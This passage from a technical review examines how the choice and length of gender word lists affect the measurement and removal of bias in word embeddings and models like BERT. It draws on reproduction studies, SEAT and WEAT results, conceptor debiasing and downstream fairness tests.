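Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *[Re] Badder Seeds*. They had to rewrite all the code because the original was not public, and they could not reproduce the vocabulary sizes. They confirmed that published lists of female words give widely varying results and that shuffling usually weakens the first component. They also confirmed the negative correlation on Wikipedia and found it in the New York Times articles, which the original paper had not plotted. In the two Goodreads collections, however, the correlation was close to zero or slightly positive. When they used coherence instead of explained variance, similar lists did worse in all four collections. The general warning holds up fairly well,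 but its strength depends on the text and the measure of success.

### One profession, opposite biases

A simpler experiment changes only the pair of words that represents gender. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, took 320 professions and the ten pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and asked whether each pair placed each profession on the female or the male side. They used the Google News embedding and three ways of scoring:

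- DB/WA is a profession's cosine with one word of the pair minus its cosine with the other, as in WEAT with a single word on each side.
- RIPA (relational inner product association) projects the profession's vector onto the difference between the two words, without first scaling the vectors to the same length.
- NBM (neighbourhood bias metric) looks at the profession's 100 nearest neighbours and counts how many lean towards each gender.

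Agreement between the ten word pairs, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), was 0.45 for DB/WA, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for NBM. Only about a quarter of the professions had the same direction of bias with all ten pairs under DB/WA or RIPA, and fewer than 15% did under NBM. Under RIPA, for example, "surgeon" has a male bias with the pair "she" and "he" but a female bias with "woman" and "man".

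Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a profession with almost no gender association can change sign after a tiny shift. But changing the word pair also moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation in 66% to 71% of cases, depending on the measure. Small changes in word form also affected the results. DB/WA with "she" and "he" scores "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female. Agreement between "gal" and "guy" and the same pair capitalised was only 0.03, hardly better than chance.

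For a given pair, DB/WA and RIPA had an average agreement of 0.83, so the choice of words mattered more than the choice between these two formulas. Zhang and colleagues found that neutral opposites such as "she" and "he" were the most robust, but no pair was best for everything. They also tested traits that a 1970s psychological questionnaire classes as masculine or feminine, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". "Mother" and "father" matched those stereotypes best, with an agreement of about 0.45, while "woman" and "man" did little better than chance.

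The same paper casts doubt on the analogy between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" that made gender directions famous. Completing the analogy means subtracting "man" from "computer programmer" and adding "woman". But "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77 in this embedding, so the answer will be some word close to "computer programmer". The same arithmetic gives "man is to apple as woman is to apples". This is a good reason to distrust analogies as a measure of bias, but similarity alone doesn't explain why the nearby word was "homemaker" rather than another job in computing.

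### Choosing words to get a result

Someone could also choose words deliberately to change a result. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how to do this with WEAT by comparing "door" with "curtain". "Door" came out as significantly more male when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman". With "boyish" and "girlish", the result was inconclusive.

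Each list in this example has only one word, which makes the result less alarming. With one target word on each side, the effect size is the difference between two scores divided by half the absolute value of that difference, so it is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. The significance test isn't informative either, since there are only two ways to assign two words to two groups. Published tests use longer lists, which are harder to manipulate. Still, the example shows that a large effect size can occur even when the association is weak.

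Ethayarajh and colleagues found a second weakness that longer lists don't automatically remove. In word2vec and GloVe, the length of a word's vector depends on how often the word occurs. WEAT uses cosines, which divide inner products by these lengths. If a neutral word has equal inner products with "he" and "she" but one pronoun is more frequent, the cosines differ and WEAT measures a bias. The researchers note that common pairs such as "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies in most texts, so the problem is more serious for less obvious lists.

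RIPA was proposed partly because it was expected to give stable results when the word pair changed, for example from "man" and "woman" to "king" and "queen". When Zhang and colleagues tested this change, the measured bias switched direction for 91 of the 320 professions. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) computes RIPA with every combination of the feminine and masculine words in WEAT and reports the minimum, median and maximum, so readers can see how far the score depends on the pair.

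### Evidence that longer lists are reliable

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, reached a more favourable result. They trained word2vec and GloVe on Wikipedia and on two Reddit forums, running each combination from 32 random starting points, and scored thousands of words with 23 gender pairs. Most words and pairs gave consistent scores across the 32 runs, so the measures reflect more than random variation in training. Rare words gave less consistent scores, which is a reason to keep them off a list. Plural pairs such as "boys" and "girls" were also less consistent than singular ones.

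They then asked whether the 23 pairs agree with each other, using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the items on a questionnaire measure the same thing. Most values exceeded 0.7, the usual threshold. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the two results are compatible, because alpha rises with the number of items. In its simplest form,

α = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

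where n is the number of pairs and r is the average correlation between the scores from two pairs. With 23 pairs, α reaches 0.7 when r is only about 0.09. An average over many pairs can therefore be dependable even if any two of them often disagree. The finding supports long lists for measurement and gives little comfort to anyone who relies on "she" and "he" alone.

The consistency of a set of target words varied with the text. Mathematics words, for example, gave consistent results on a science forum but much less consistent ones on a history forum. DB/WA, RIPA and NBM agreed poorly with each other by Du and colleagues' main statistic, although their scores for target words correlated at 0.84 to 0.92. Reliability also doesn't establish validity, since twenty-three pairs could agree perfectly and still measure something other than the stereotypes people care about.

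### What we know about contextual embeddings

Antoniak and Mimno, Zhang and colleagues, and Du and colleagues ran their experiments on static embeddings. Antoniak and Mimno expected their results to extend to contextual embeddings but did not test this. They cite Sedoc and Ungar (2019), who used contextual embeddings and found that names and pronouns can yield different bias directions, some of which represented an unintended property, such as age instead of gender. Du and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues (2020), who found that bias scores for contextual embeddings can be unstable because training does not fully determine the model.

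Another reason to expect the choice of words to matter for Context-debias is that it represents each attribute word by a static average, so problems with rare, ambiguous or off-topic attribute words should carry over. The findings about pairs should not carry over, and the proof about word frequency applies only to models like word2vec and GloVe. It is harder to say how much a different list would change the scores of a model like BERT, and the conflicting SEAT results for BERT-large are only a hint.

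### When the same words debias and test

When researchers test a method with the same words they used to debias, the result may show only that training reached its target. Ethayarajh and colleagues formalise this for projection on static embeddings. They call a word unbiased with respect to a pair, such as "man" and "woman", if its co-occurrence statistics with both members are equal. They prove that, under certain conditions, subtracting every direction spanned by the listed pairs makes all other words unbiased with respect to those pairs. The proof covers only those pairs. The difference between "policeman" and "policewoman" may not match the one between "man" and "woman", so a word can be neutral on one pair and biased on the other.

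The Context-debias word lists share mainly attribute words with SEAT-7 and SEAT-8. Most of the target words in those tests, such as those for science and the arts, are not on the lists, so the tests are only partly circular. The SEAT test by Tokpo and colleagues also shares target words with the lists, so the large improvement there is weaker evidence of generalisation. The same debiased model got worse on the log probability score.

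But overlap doesn't guarantee a good SEAT score. If debiasing shrinks every association to a tenth of its size, the numerator and denominator of the effect size shrink equally and the score stays the same. Once the associations are close to zero, small irregularities can produce a large score in either direction. A SEAT effect size can therefore overstate the bias that remains after successful training. It can also miss bias involving words outside the lists.

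The clearest way to detect circularity is to score listed and off-list words separately, as Zhao and colleagues did for GN-GloVe. Their SemBias test has 440 questions, each with four pairs of words. One pair is gendered by definition ("waiter" and "waitress"), one is a stereotype ("doctor" and "nurse"), and two are unrelated to gender. The embedding is scored correct if the difference within the definitional pair is the closest of the four to the difference between "he" and "she". The test uses 22 definitional pairs, 20 of which were also in the training lists. The other two appear in 40 questions.

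| Embedding | Correct, all 440 questions | Correct, 40 questions with unseen pairs | Stereotype chosen, all questions | Stereotype chosen, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 57.5% | 10.9% | 20% |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 84.1% | 25% | 6.4% | 27.5% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 75% | 1.4% | 15% |

The percentages imply that GN-GloVe got all 400 questions with training pairs right and ten of the 40 with unseen pairs wrong. Hard debiasing did worse than no debiasing on the unseen pairs, perhaps because it treated the words in those pairs as neutral and removed the gender difference that the test measures.

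Zhao and colleagues concluded that GN-GloVe generalises, since it beat ordinary GloVe on the unseen pairs. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* concluded from the same figures that it does not generalise well. The figures partly support both conclusions. The unseen pairs are harder even for ordinary GloVe, and GN-GloVe improved on it by 17.5 percentage points there, so some of the benefit carried over. But GN-GloVe still chose the stereotype six times on those pairs, compared with eight for ordinary GloVe, whereas it never did so on the training pairs. With only two unseen pairs, a different choice of words could easily have changed the result.

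## How does the content of the list change what debiasing does?

The two unseen pairs in the GN-GloVe test were attribute words, but for Context-debias, gaps in the target list probably matter more, because even a list of 166 professions leaves out most words that carry a gender stereotype. Whether training on "nurse" also reduces bias in a missing word such as "midwife" depends on what the model's representations of the two words have in common.

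### How training on one word changes another

In a toy model with a single layer, the encoder turns an input vector x into an embedding by multiplying it by a weight matrix, E(x) = Wx, and a fixed vector v of length 1 represents gender. The gender component of a listed word t is gₜ = v · Wxₜ. The encoder is trained to reduce gₜ², which is the Context-debias loss for one target word, one sentence and one attribute vector.

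The gradient of gₜ² with respect to W is 2gₜ v xₜᵀ. A step of gradient descent subtracts this from W, scaled by the step size η:

W(new) = W − 2η gₜ v xₜᵀ

An off-list word u passes through the same matrix, so its gender component changes too. Since v · v = 1,

gᵤ(new) = gᵤ − 2η gₜ (xₜ · xᵤ)

A training step on a listed word changes an off-list word's gender component by −2 × the step size × the listed word's gender component × the overlap between the two inputs. This change doesn't depend on the off-list word's own gender component, so a step that debiases the listed word can move the off-list word's component either toward zero or away from it.

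In an example with invented numbers, positive values mean feminine, the step size is 0.5, all inputs have length 1, and "nurse" is the only listed word. One step moves "nurse" from 0.5 to 0. "Midwife" also starts at 0.5 and has an overlap of 0.8 with "nurse", so it falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. "Forklift" starts at −0.4 and has an overlap of 0.1 with "nurse", so it moves to −0.4 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.45. The step removes most of the bias from the similar word but slightly increases the bias of the word with the opposite stereotype.

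Further training on "nurse" changes nothing, because its gender component is already zero, but adding a second word to the list can help. If "mechanic" is at −0.5 and has an overlap of 0.8 with "forklift" and none with "nurse", adding it brings "forklift" to −0.05. In this model, an off-list word keeps only the gender that comes from the part of its input that no combination of listed words can reproduce. Ten similar caring professions would therefore cover less of other words' inputs than a few jobs from different fields would.

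A deep network is more complicated than this illustration. For a small training step, the similarity between the two words' gradients replaces xₜ · xᵤ. This similarity is large when the same weight changes move both embeddings in the same way. It depends on the sentences around the words, shifts during training and can be negative. Context-debias also uses hundreds of attribute vectors, which move as the weights change, and its regulariser resists some of the movement. The formula suggests which off-list words should benefit, but not by how much.

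### Stereotypes that survive between neutral words

A word can lose its gender component and still keep its stereotyped neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed this for two static embeddings, hard-debiased word2vec and GN-GloVe. They set aside words that are gendered by definition and ranked the rest by their original position on the line from "she" to "he". They first had a clustering algorithm sort the 500 most feminine and 500 most masculine words into two groups without seeing their labels. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and had it predict the original leaning of the other 4,000. Guessing would give about 50% in either test.

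| Embedding | Clustering accuracy, before | Clustering accuracy, after | Classifier accuracy, before | Classifier accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-debiased word2vec | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

"Before" means the embedding without debiasing. The drop is small because debiasing removes roughly the same component from all the feminine-leaning words, so they stay close to each other. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg also counted the masculine-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 with hard debiasing, and from 0.82 to 0.79 with GN-GloVe.

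A longer list of words to correct would not have removed the remaining bias, because hard debiasing had already neutralised every word that it didn't class as gendered. The limit comes from the attribute words, which define the only direction that the method removes. Stereotyped associations also remained when Gonen and Goldberg used first names to represent gender in WEAT's mathematics and science tests. They were significant at the 0.05 level in both debiased embeddings, although one of the four results was borderline.

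The accuracies probably overstate the stereotyping that remains. The most masculine words included "teammates" and "knee_surgery", and the most feminine ones included "sew" and "breastfeeding". An algorithm that separated sport from clothing and childcare would score well, but an embedding should keep those topics. Gonen and Goldberg still worry about such clues, because a résumé filter that never sees "he" or "she" could learn to favour words from one cluster. Their experiments show that gender is recoverable, but they don't show that any particular system uses it.

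Context-debias may remove more than these two methods, because it penalises overlap with every attribute word rather than with a single direction. But no term in its loss compares "nurse" with "receptionist", so both words can move away from the attribute words and stay close to each other. Gonen and Goldberg's experiments came before Context-debias, and Tokpo and colleagues later tested it for leftover gender information.

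### Adding first names to the attribute words

A different attribute list can reduce the clustering. An earlier version of CDA swapped 124 pairs of attribute words such as "man" and "woman". In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) added 2,500 pairs of first names from United States Social Security records. They trained word2vec on news articles and on Wikipedia to test the change.

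The name list pairs each name with one for the other gender that is about as common and as strongly gendered. Swapping "John" with "Taylor" would often leave the gender of a sentence unchanged, since many men are called Taylor. Swapping "James" with "Sybil" would make a rare name common, and "Sybil" would then appear mostly in contexts that used to be masculine.

Only the versions of CDA that also swapped names made the biased words cluster much less by gender, cutting the score for how well the clusters matched gender by 49% on average. Swapping names also improved some ordinary WEAT scores. In the news embeddings, the effect size for arts and mathematics was 1.32 without debiasing, 0.67 with plain CDA and −0.49 with names swapped. For arts and science, the figures were 1.50, 1.05 and 0.34. Both tests represent gender with pronouns and similar words, which plain CDA had already swapped,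 so the gain doesn't come from testing on the added names. A likely reason is that swapping names changes sentences where the name is the only gendered word, such as "Tom won the contract".

The benefit was smaller on Wikipedia, where the score for arts and science fell from 1.66 with plain CDA to 1.54 with names. Still, the result is relevant to Context-debias, because its attribute list probably has no first names and nobody seems to have tried adding them.

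### Words held out of training

The most direct way to test coverage would be to split the target list in two, debias with one half and measure bias on the other. Kaneko and Bollegala did not do this, and nobody else appears to have done it for Context-debias with its gender lists.

The closest substitute is *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues, 2022), which applies the same objective to a different stereotype. It draws on a psychological theory that people judge social groups by their warmth and competence. The attribute words were terms for warmth, coldness, competence and incompetence, and the target words were first names, including 20 common among African Americans and 20 common among European Americans. Ungless and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to make the names orthogonal to the attribute words, using the same weighting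 of the two losses as Context-debias.

The names in the bias test were deliberately left out of training. The test resembles WEAT but combines results from many natural sentences. Before debiasing, the model associated European American names with warmth and African American names with coldness, with an effect size of 0.77. Debiasing changed this to −0.12, which was not significant. The effect size for competence went from 0.67 to −0.18. Associations with words missing from the attribute list also weakened. For example, the effect size for pleasant and unpleasant words fell from 0.47 to 0.16.

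This is good evidence that the objective can affect off-list words, but the conditions were favourable. First names play similar roles in similar sentences, so they are closely related, like "nurse" and "midwife". The training and test sentences both came from Reddit, and Ungless and colleagues say that the result might not hold on other text. They also did not run a control with arbitrary words, so some of the reduction could be a general effect of fine-tuning.

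A test with synonyms gave less encouraging results for gender. In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used sentences from StereoSet to train small networks to adjust some of a language model's weights so that it would give stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences the same probability. The words that fill the blanks in these sentences play a role similar to target words, and the training and test sets had none in common. But the networks also took the test sentences as input when computing the adjustments, so the main scores are a weaker test of generalisation than the separate word sets suggest.

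Xu and colleagues then replaced the words in the blanks with synonyms from WordNet. The table gives the gender stereotype scores, where 50 is ideal.

| Model | Original words, before | Original words, after | Synonyms, before | Synonyms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.58 | 49.42 | 52.53 | 52.53 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.25 | 48.59 | 51.79 | 51.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.19 | 46.24 | 48.20 | 58.17 |
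| Llama 3 8B | 72.25 | 49.18 | 45.37 | 49.19 |

With synonyms, only Llama 3 improved. Two models hardly changed, and Mistral's score rose from slightly below 50 to well above it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method removes bias from related words in most cases. That is true for race, where all four models improved, and for religion, where three did.

The gender result is hard to interpret because the models showed little bias on the synonyms before debiasing. WordNet often suggests words that don't fit a sentence, and an awkward synonym may no longer express the stereotype. The table may also contain an error, since 58.17 appears three times, including for Mistral on both gender and religion. The test therefore gives little support for generalisation on gender, but it isn't strong evidence against it.

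### The same words in random roles

Kaneko and Bollegala ran one experiment that changed the lists in Context-debias. They pooled the attribute and target words, picked new attribute and target words at random from the pool, and debiased as usual, so "uncle" could become a target word and "nurse" an attribute word.

One of their measures was the inference test of Dev and colleagues, which pairs sentences such as "The nurse bought a car" and "The woman bought a car". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so the right answer is "neutral", and any other answer implies an assumption about the nurse's gender. The Net Neutral score is the average probability, as a percentage, that the model gives to "neutral". BERT scored 82.3 originally, 85.8 after debiasing with random roles and 87.8 with the real lists. Random roles produced 3.5 of the 5.5 points, or about 64% of the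 gain. The share of pairs for which the model gave "neutral" a probability of at least 0.7 rose similarly, from 83.2% to 87.0% with random roles and to 89.3% with the real lists.

The random words that gave 64% of the benefit came from the same two lists, so many of the random pairings were still useful. If the pool had 388 attribute words and 166 target words, and the experiment drew new lists of the same sizes, about 42% of the pairings would still combine a gendered word with a stereotyped one. The order matters little, because the loss uses an inner product, which is the same for "nurse" and "she" in either order. The experiment therefore tests whether words need to be in the correct role, as attribute or target, and doesn't show that any list of words would give the same benefit. Testing that would require training on unrelated words, such as "table" and "river".

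SEAT leads to a different conclusion for some models. The next table shows the average absolute score on SEAT-6, SEAT-7 and SEAT-8 for BERT and four related models.

| Model | Original | Random roles | Real lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| ALBERT | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ELECTRA | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The real lists did better than random roles on every model, which supports Kaneko and Bollegala's view that Context-debias is more than a general constraint on the weights. The advantage is large for RoBERTa and ALBERT but very small for BERT and DistilBERT. Kaneko and Bollegala describe random roles as ineffective on models other than BERT, yet RoBERTa's average fell by more than a third with them. They report only one result per model, so a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

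### Mixing different kinds of attribute word

Even a list of only gendered words can represent something other than gender. Sedoc and Ungar (2019), in *The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification*, tested this in BERT and in ELMo, an earlier contextual model. They collected the embeddings of a few attribute words in many sentences and found the direction in which the embeddings varied most. For "man" and "woman" in ELMo, this direction separated the two words cleanly. When they added "boy" and "girl", it separated adults from children. When they added "Mary" and "John" instead of "boy" and "girl", it separated names from other words.

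Even a word pair that looks ideal can fail to capture gender. In ELMo, the main directions for "John" and "Mary" separated "man" from "woman", but those for "male" and "female" did not. Sedoc and Ungar explain that people rarely use "male" and "female" as nouns for people and apply them more often to animals, or to someone who departs from a stereotype, as in "male model". Their evidence is plots for a handful of words, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

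Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided much of this problem by taking the difference within each pair, which cancels what "boy" and "girl" share. Sedoc and Ungar's method does not take differences. It uses a conceptor, a matrix that captures the directions in which a set of embeddings varies. If the k embeddings are the columns of a matrix Z, then

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R = (1/k) ZZᵀ

Debiasing multiplies each embedding by I − C, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In a direction where the listed words have variance σ, this keeps a fraction 1 / (1 + α²σ) of the embedding's component in that direction, where α controls the strength of debiasing. With α = 1, it keeps 10% where the variance is 9, half where it is 1 and 91% where it is 0.1. Projection, by contrast, either removes the component completely or leaves it unchanged.

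Context-debias has a similar weakness, as one can see by rewriting its loss for a single target embedding e:

Σₐ (vₐ · e)² = eᵀ (Σₐ vₐvₐᵀ) e

The matrix in brackets has the same form as ZZᵀ, but with one average vector per attribute word instead of one vector per occurrence. The loss therefore applies the heaviest penalty in the directions where the attribute vectors are collectively largest, whether or not those directions represent gender. A large group of similar entries also outweighs a small one, so adding thousands of first names to the list would make Context-debias mainly a method for separating professions from names.

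Sedoc and Ungar's solution is to divide the list into groups of similar words, compute a conceptor for each group and combine the conceptors with an operation called OR. This gives each group equal weight, however many words it has. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, tested the idea on five embeddings. They used a short list of pronouns and common words such as "brother" and "aunt", an extended list that included "prince" and "hostess", and a list of first names. They tried each list alone, all three pooled into one, and all three combined with OR.

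The choice of list made a large difference. In the career and family test, GloVe started with an effect size of 1.78. The short list reduced it to 0.13, the extended list to 0.36 and the names to 0.78. For ELMo, which started at 1.79, the extended list worked best, reducing the effect size to 0.06, while the short list reduced it only to 0.70. BERT started at 1.21, and the short and extended lists both raised it slightly.

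Karve and colleagues conclude that OR generally works better than pooling, but their figures support this only weakly. They ran three gender tests on each of the five embeddings. OR brought the score closer to zero than pooling did in eight of the 15 cases, left it further away in six and tied in one. OR often overshot, turning a stereotyped association into its opposite. It looks better if any low score counts as a success, but that would include reversed associations, which are still biases.

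### Longer and shorter attribute lists

*Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* says the poor BERT results came from the wrong choice of attribute words. The researchers also fixed errors in the code, averaged the embeddings of the pieces when BERT split a word, and used a smaller BERT and a different test, so the word lists may not be the whole explanation. But they compared lists of very different lengths on the same model, which makes this the most useful experiment on list size for a contextual model.

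The table gives the average size of six SEAT scores after debiasing. Before debiasing, BERT's average was 0.620. The rows differ in which text the sentences containing the listed words came from.

| Text | 22 common words | 388 extended words | 7,578 names | All pooled | All joined by OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown Corpus (mixed genres) | 0.464 | 0.386 | 0.387 | 0.396 | 0.358 |
| Film reviews | 0.488 | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.416 |
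| Reddit | 0.580 | 0.507 | 0.612 | 0.514 | 0.523 |

The extended list did better than the 22 common words on all three texts, even though those 22 words come from WEAT's own attribute lists and should have benefited from the overlap with SEAT. It did well despite including the GN-GloVe words, some of which are odd. Length alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the list of names is almost 20 times as long and never did better than the extended list.

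The paper calls OR the most robust choice, but in this table it is best only on the Brown Corpus. Small differences mean little, because the paper gives 0.387 in one table and 0.346 in another for what seems to be the same setting, the extended list with film reviews. The source of the sentences mattered at least as much as the list. The same 388 words gave 0.386 with sentences from the Brown Corpus and 0.507 with sentences from Reddit.

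The researchers also shortened the lists by removing outliers, meaning words whose embeddings lay far from the rest. With the Brown Corpus, cutting the names from 7,578 to 5,443 improved the score from 0.387 to 0.322. Cutting the extended list from 388 words to 364 made almost no difference, but cutting it to 67 raised the score to 0.510, which is worse than the score for the 22 common words. Which words remain on a list therefore matters more than how many there are. On Reddit, removing outliers left a list of 4,942 names, and debiasing with it made BERT more biased than before, at 0.665. The best overall score, 0.311, is probably optimistic, because the researchers used SEAT both to choose the settings and to report the result.

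These experiments changed only attribute words, since conceptors don't use a target list. No published experiment seems to have varied the length of either Context-debias list while keeping everything else the same. *General Phrase Debiaser* (2023) extends the Context-debias gender list to build training data for a method that works on whole phrases, but it also changes the training objective, so its results can't isolate the effect of the extra entries. It also uses a weak version of Context-debias for comparison. The BERT figures it quotes average 0.53 and match the sentence-level variant, whereas the token-level variant that Kaneko and Bollegala recommend averages 0.46.

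## Does debiasing carry over to real tasks and other kinds of text?

The practical test of a debiased model is whether it treats women and men alike after someone fine-tunes it for a task. Tokpo and colleagues tested this for Context-debias, SentenceDebias and CDA, using BERT-large and ALBERT-large (ALBERT's layers share their weights). They first measured the bias inside each debiased model, then trained classifiers on top of it.

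### Gender information left in the models

The first two measures in the table are SEAT and the log probability score, where lower is better. The last two columns come from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict gender from a word's embedding.

| Model | Method | SEAT effect size | Log probability score | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | None | 1.675 | 1.301 | 78% | 0.20 |
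| BERT-large | Context-debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 62% | 0.16 |
| BERT-large | SentenceDebias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 76% | 0.02 |
| BERT-large | CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 75% | 0.16 |
| ALBERT-large | None | 1.715 | 0.870 | 83% | 0.33 |
| ALBERT-large | Context-debias | 0.244 | 1.343 | 63% | 0.19 |
| ALBERT-large | SentenceDebias | 1.717 | 0.187 | 82% | 0.02 |
| ALBERT-large | CDA | 1.170 | 0.654 | 63% | 0.12 |

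Context-debias cut the SEAT score by about 85% in both models but raised the log probability score. SentenceDebias left the SEAT score unchanged and lowered the log probability score. Tokpo and colleagues warn that the log probability score overstates how well SentenceDebias works. The method alters the vector the model uses to fill the blank, so "he" and "she" get similar scores whatever the profession, but it leaves the model's inner layers unchanged.

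The probe is a linear classifier trained on sentences containing attribute words to tell the embeddings of feminine words from those of masculine ones. It was right at least 94% of the time on attribute words it had not seen, where it couldn't succeed by memorising words. It was then applied to stereotyped words in sentences with no attribute word. Its score is how often it classes these words according to the stereotype, such as "nurse" as feminine or "engineer" as masculine, so 50% would mean that it finds no stereotype. Confidence is the average distance of its predicted probability from 0.5.

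By this test, Context-debias removed more than half of the stereotype information, while SentenceDebias removed almost none. After SentenceDebias, the probe's predicted probabilities were close to 50%, but its predictions were correct about as often as before. A task classifier could learn to amplify this weak signal.

The stereotyped words in the probe came from the Context-debias target list, so the 62% describes words that the method had trained on, and a longer list would not have helped with those. The probe may also miss some of the remaining gender information, because it learned gender from attribute words, and Context-debias pushes target words away from those. Gonen and Goldberg trained their classifier on stereotyped words instead, which is a harder test to pass.

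### Two tasks, no clear gain

Tokpo and colleagues then trained task classifiers on the Jigsaw comments and on the seven most female and seven most male professions in Bias-in-Bios. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between women and men, where 0.135 means 13.5 percentage points. In the last row, the task's training data also include a copy of each text with gendered words and names swapped, and the model itself is not debiased.

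| Method | Biographies, BERT | Biographies, ALBERT | Comments, BERT | Comments, ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.077 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.137 | 0.047 | 0.064 |
| SentenceDebias | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.074 | 0.102 |
| CDA | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
| Swapping in task data only | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.027 | 0.037 |

None of the three methods reduced the gap significantly on its own. The margins of error are mostly 0.02 or 0.03, larger than nearly all the changes. If these margins are standard deviations over the ten training runs, the BERT biography experiment could not reliably detect an improvement smaller than about 0.03. So the results rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Swapping words in the task data looks better, though its effect on the biographies is also within the margin of error.

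The methods differed more on a second measure, counterfactual fairness, which is the average change in predicted probability when the gendered words in a text are swapped. For BERT on biographies, it was 0.051 both without debiasing and with Context-debias, but 0.007 with SentenceDebias and 0.008 with swapped task data. The result for Context-debias is expected, because its regulariser is designed to preserve the gender of words like "she", so a classifier trained on such a model can still detect a person's gender from the pronouns.

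But pronouns account for little of the gap in true positive rates. With SentenceDebias, pronouns had almost no effect on the classifier's predictions, yet the gap barely changed. Deleting every gendered word on the Context-debias list and a long list of first names from the training biographies still left a gap of 0.125. The remaining gap must come from other differences between women's and men's biographies, or from the different numbers of women and men in a profession.

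### Are the listed words missing from the task?

Tokpo and colleagues suggest that Context-debias failed because its word list is limited. If the listed words are absent from the task's text or unimportant in it, debiasing them will change little. They did not test this conjecture.

The design of Bias-in-Bios makes it plausible that debiasing with word lists carries over poorly to this task. The dataset takes a person's occupation from the first sentence of the biography and gives the classifier only the rest, so the classifier is less likely to receive a word such as "nurse". *Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) includes an invented biography of a nurse that mentions weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes, none of which is on the target list that Tokpo and colleagues printed. The classifier also normally receives only the vector for a marker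 at the start of the text, and the token-level loss in Context-debias never acts on this marker directly.

CDA and SentenceDebias have no target list and did no better, which is evidence against the conjecture. Something else must be limiting those two methods, and it could be limiting Context-debias too.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, searched nine GLUE tasks for the words on the Context-debias lists, which gives a rough idea of the lists' coverage. About 11% of the items contained an occupational word, ranging from 8% for pairs of questions to 34% for a small inference task. These figures may be too high, because the program may also have matched letters inside longer words, such as "he" in "the". That would explain why it found a masculine word in all 71 items of one task and 98% of another.

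They then compared debiased and original versions of the smaller BERT on each group of items. The table shows their average results over the nine tasks, in points on a 100-point scale. Dropout, which uses no word list, here means switching off more of the network at random during training.

| Method | All items | Items with a feminine word | Items with an occupational word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-debias | −0.30 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
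| CDA | −1.03 | −1.64 | −1.09 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.59 |

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that benchmark averages underestimate the effect of debiasing on performance, because most items contain few of the affected words. Context-debias reduced performance more on occupational items than on others in all nine tasks. CDA, whose word list does not include occupations, reduced it hardly more on those items than on the rest. One would expect this pattern if a method mainly affects text containing its listed words.

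Dropout doesn't fit this pattern. It uses no word list, yet its extra loss on occupational items was 0.26 points, compared with 0.22 for Context-debias. Sentences with occupational words may be harder, so that any change to the model lowers performance more on them. Some groups are also very small. One task has only six occupational items, so a single mistake changes accuracy by almost 17 points, and one run could not produce the reported change of 1.61. The study also measured only performance, so it shows where debiasing changes a model's answers but not whether those answers became less biased.

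The 2022 study by Kaneko and colleagues is a better test of the conjecture, although they did not intend it as one. They applied Context-debias, CDA and dropout to seven models and fine-tuned the debiased models for three tasks. One was predicting occupations from biographies. The other two, the inference test from the 2021 paper and a similarity test, used sentences that name an occupation. In the similarity test, "A nurse is walking" should be as similar to "A man is walking" as to "A woman is walking".

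With all three debiasing methods, bias generally fell on the similarity test but rose on the inference test and the biographies. If missing words were the main problem, Context-debias should have done well on both the similarity and inference tests and poorly on the biographies. The word list's coverage can't explain the inference result unless the test uses occupations that the list lacks. For one version of the smaller BERT, Context-debias improved every intrinsic score but worsened all three task scores.

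### Does the task's training data bring the bias back?

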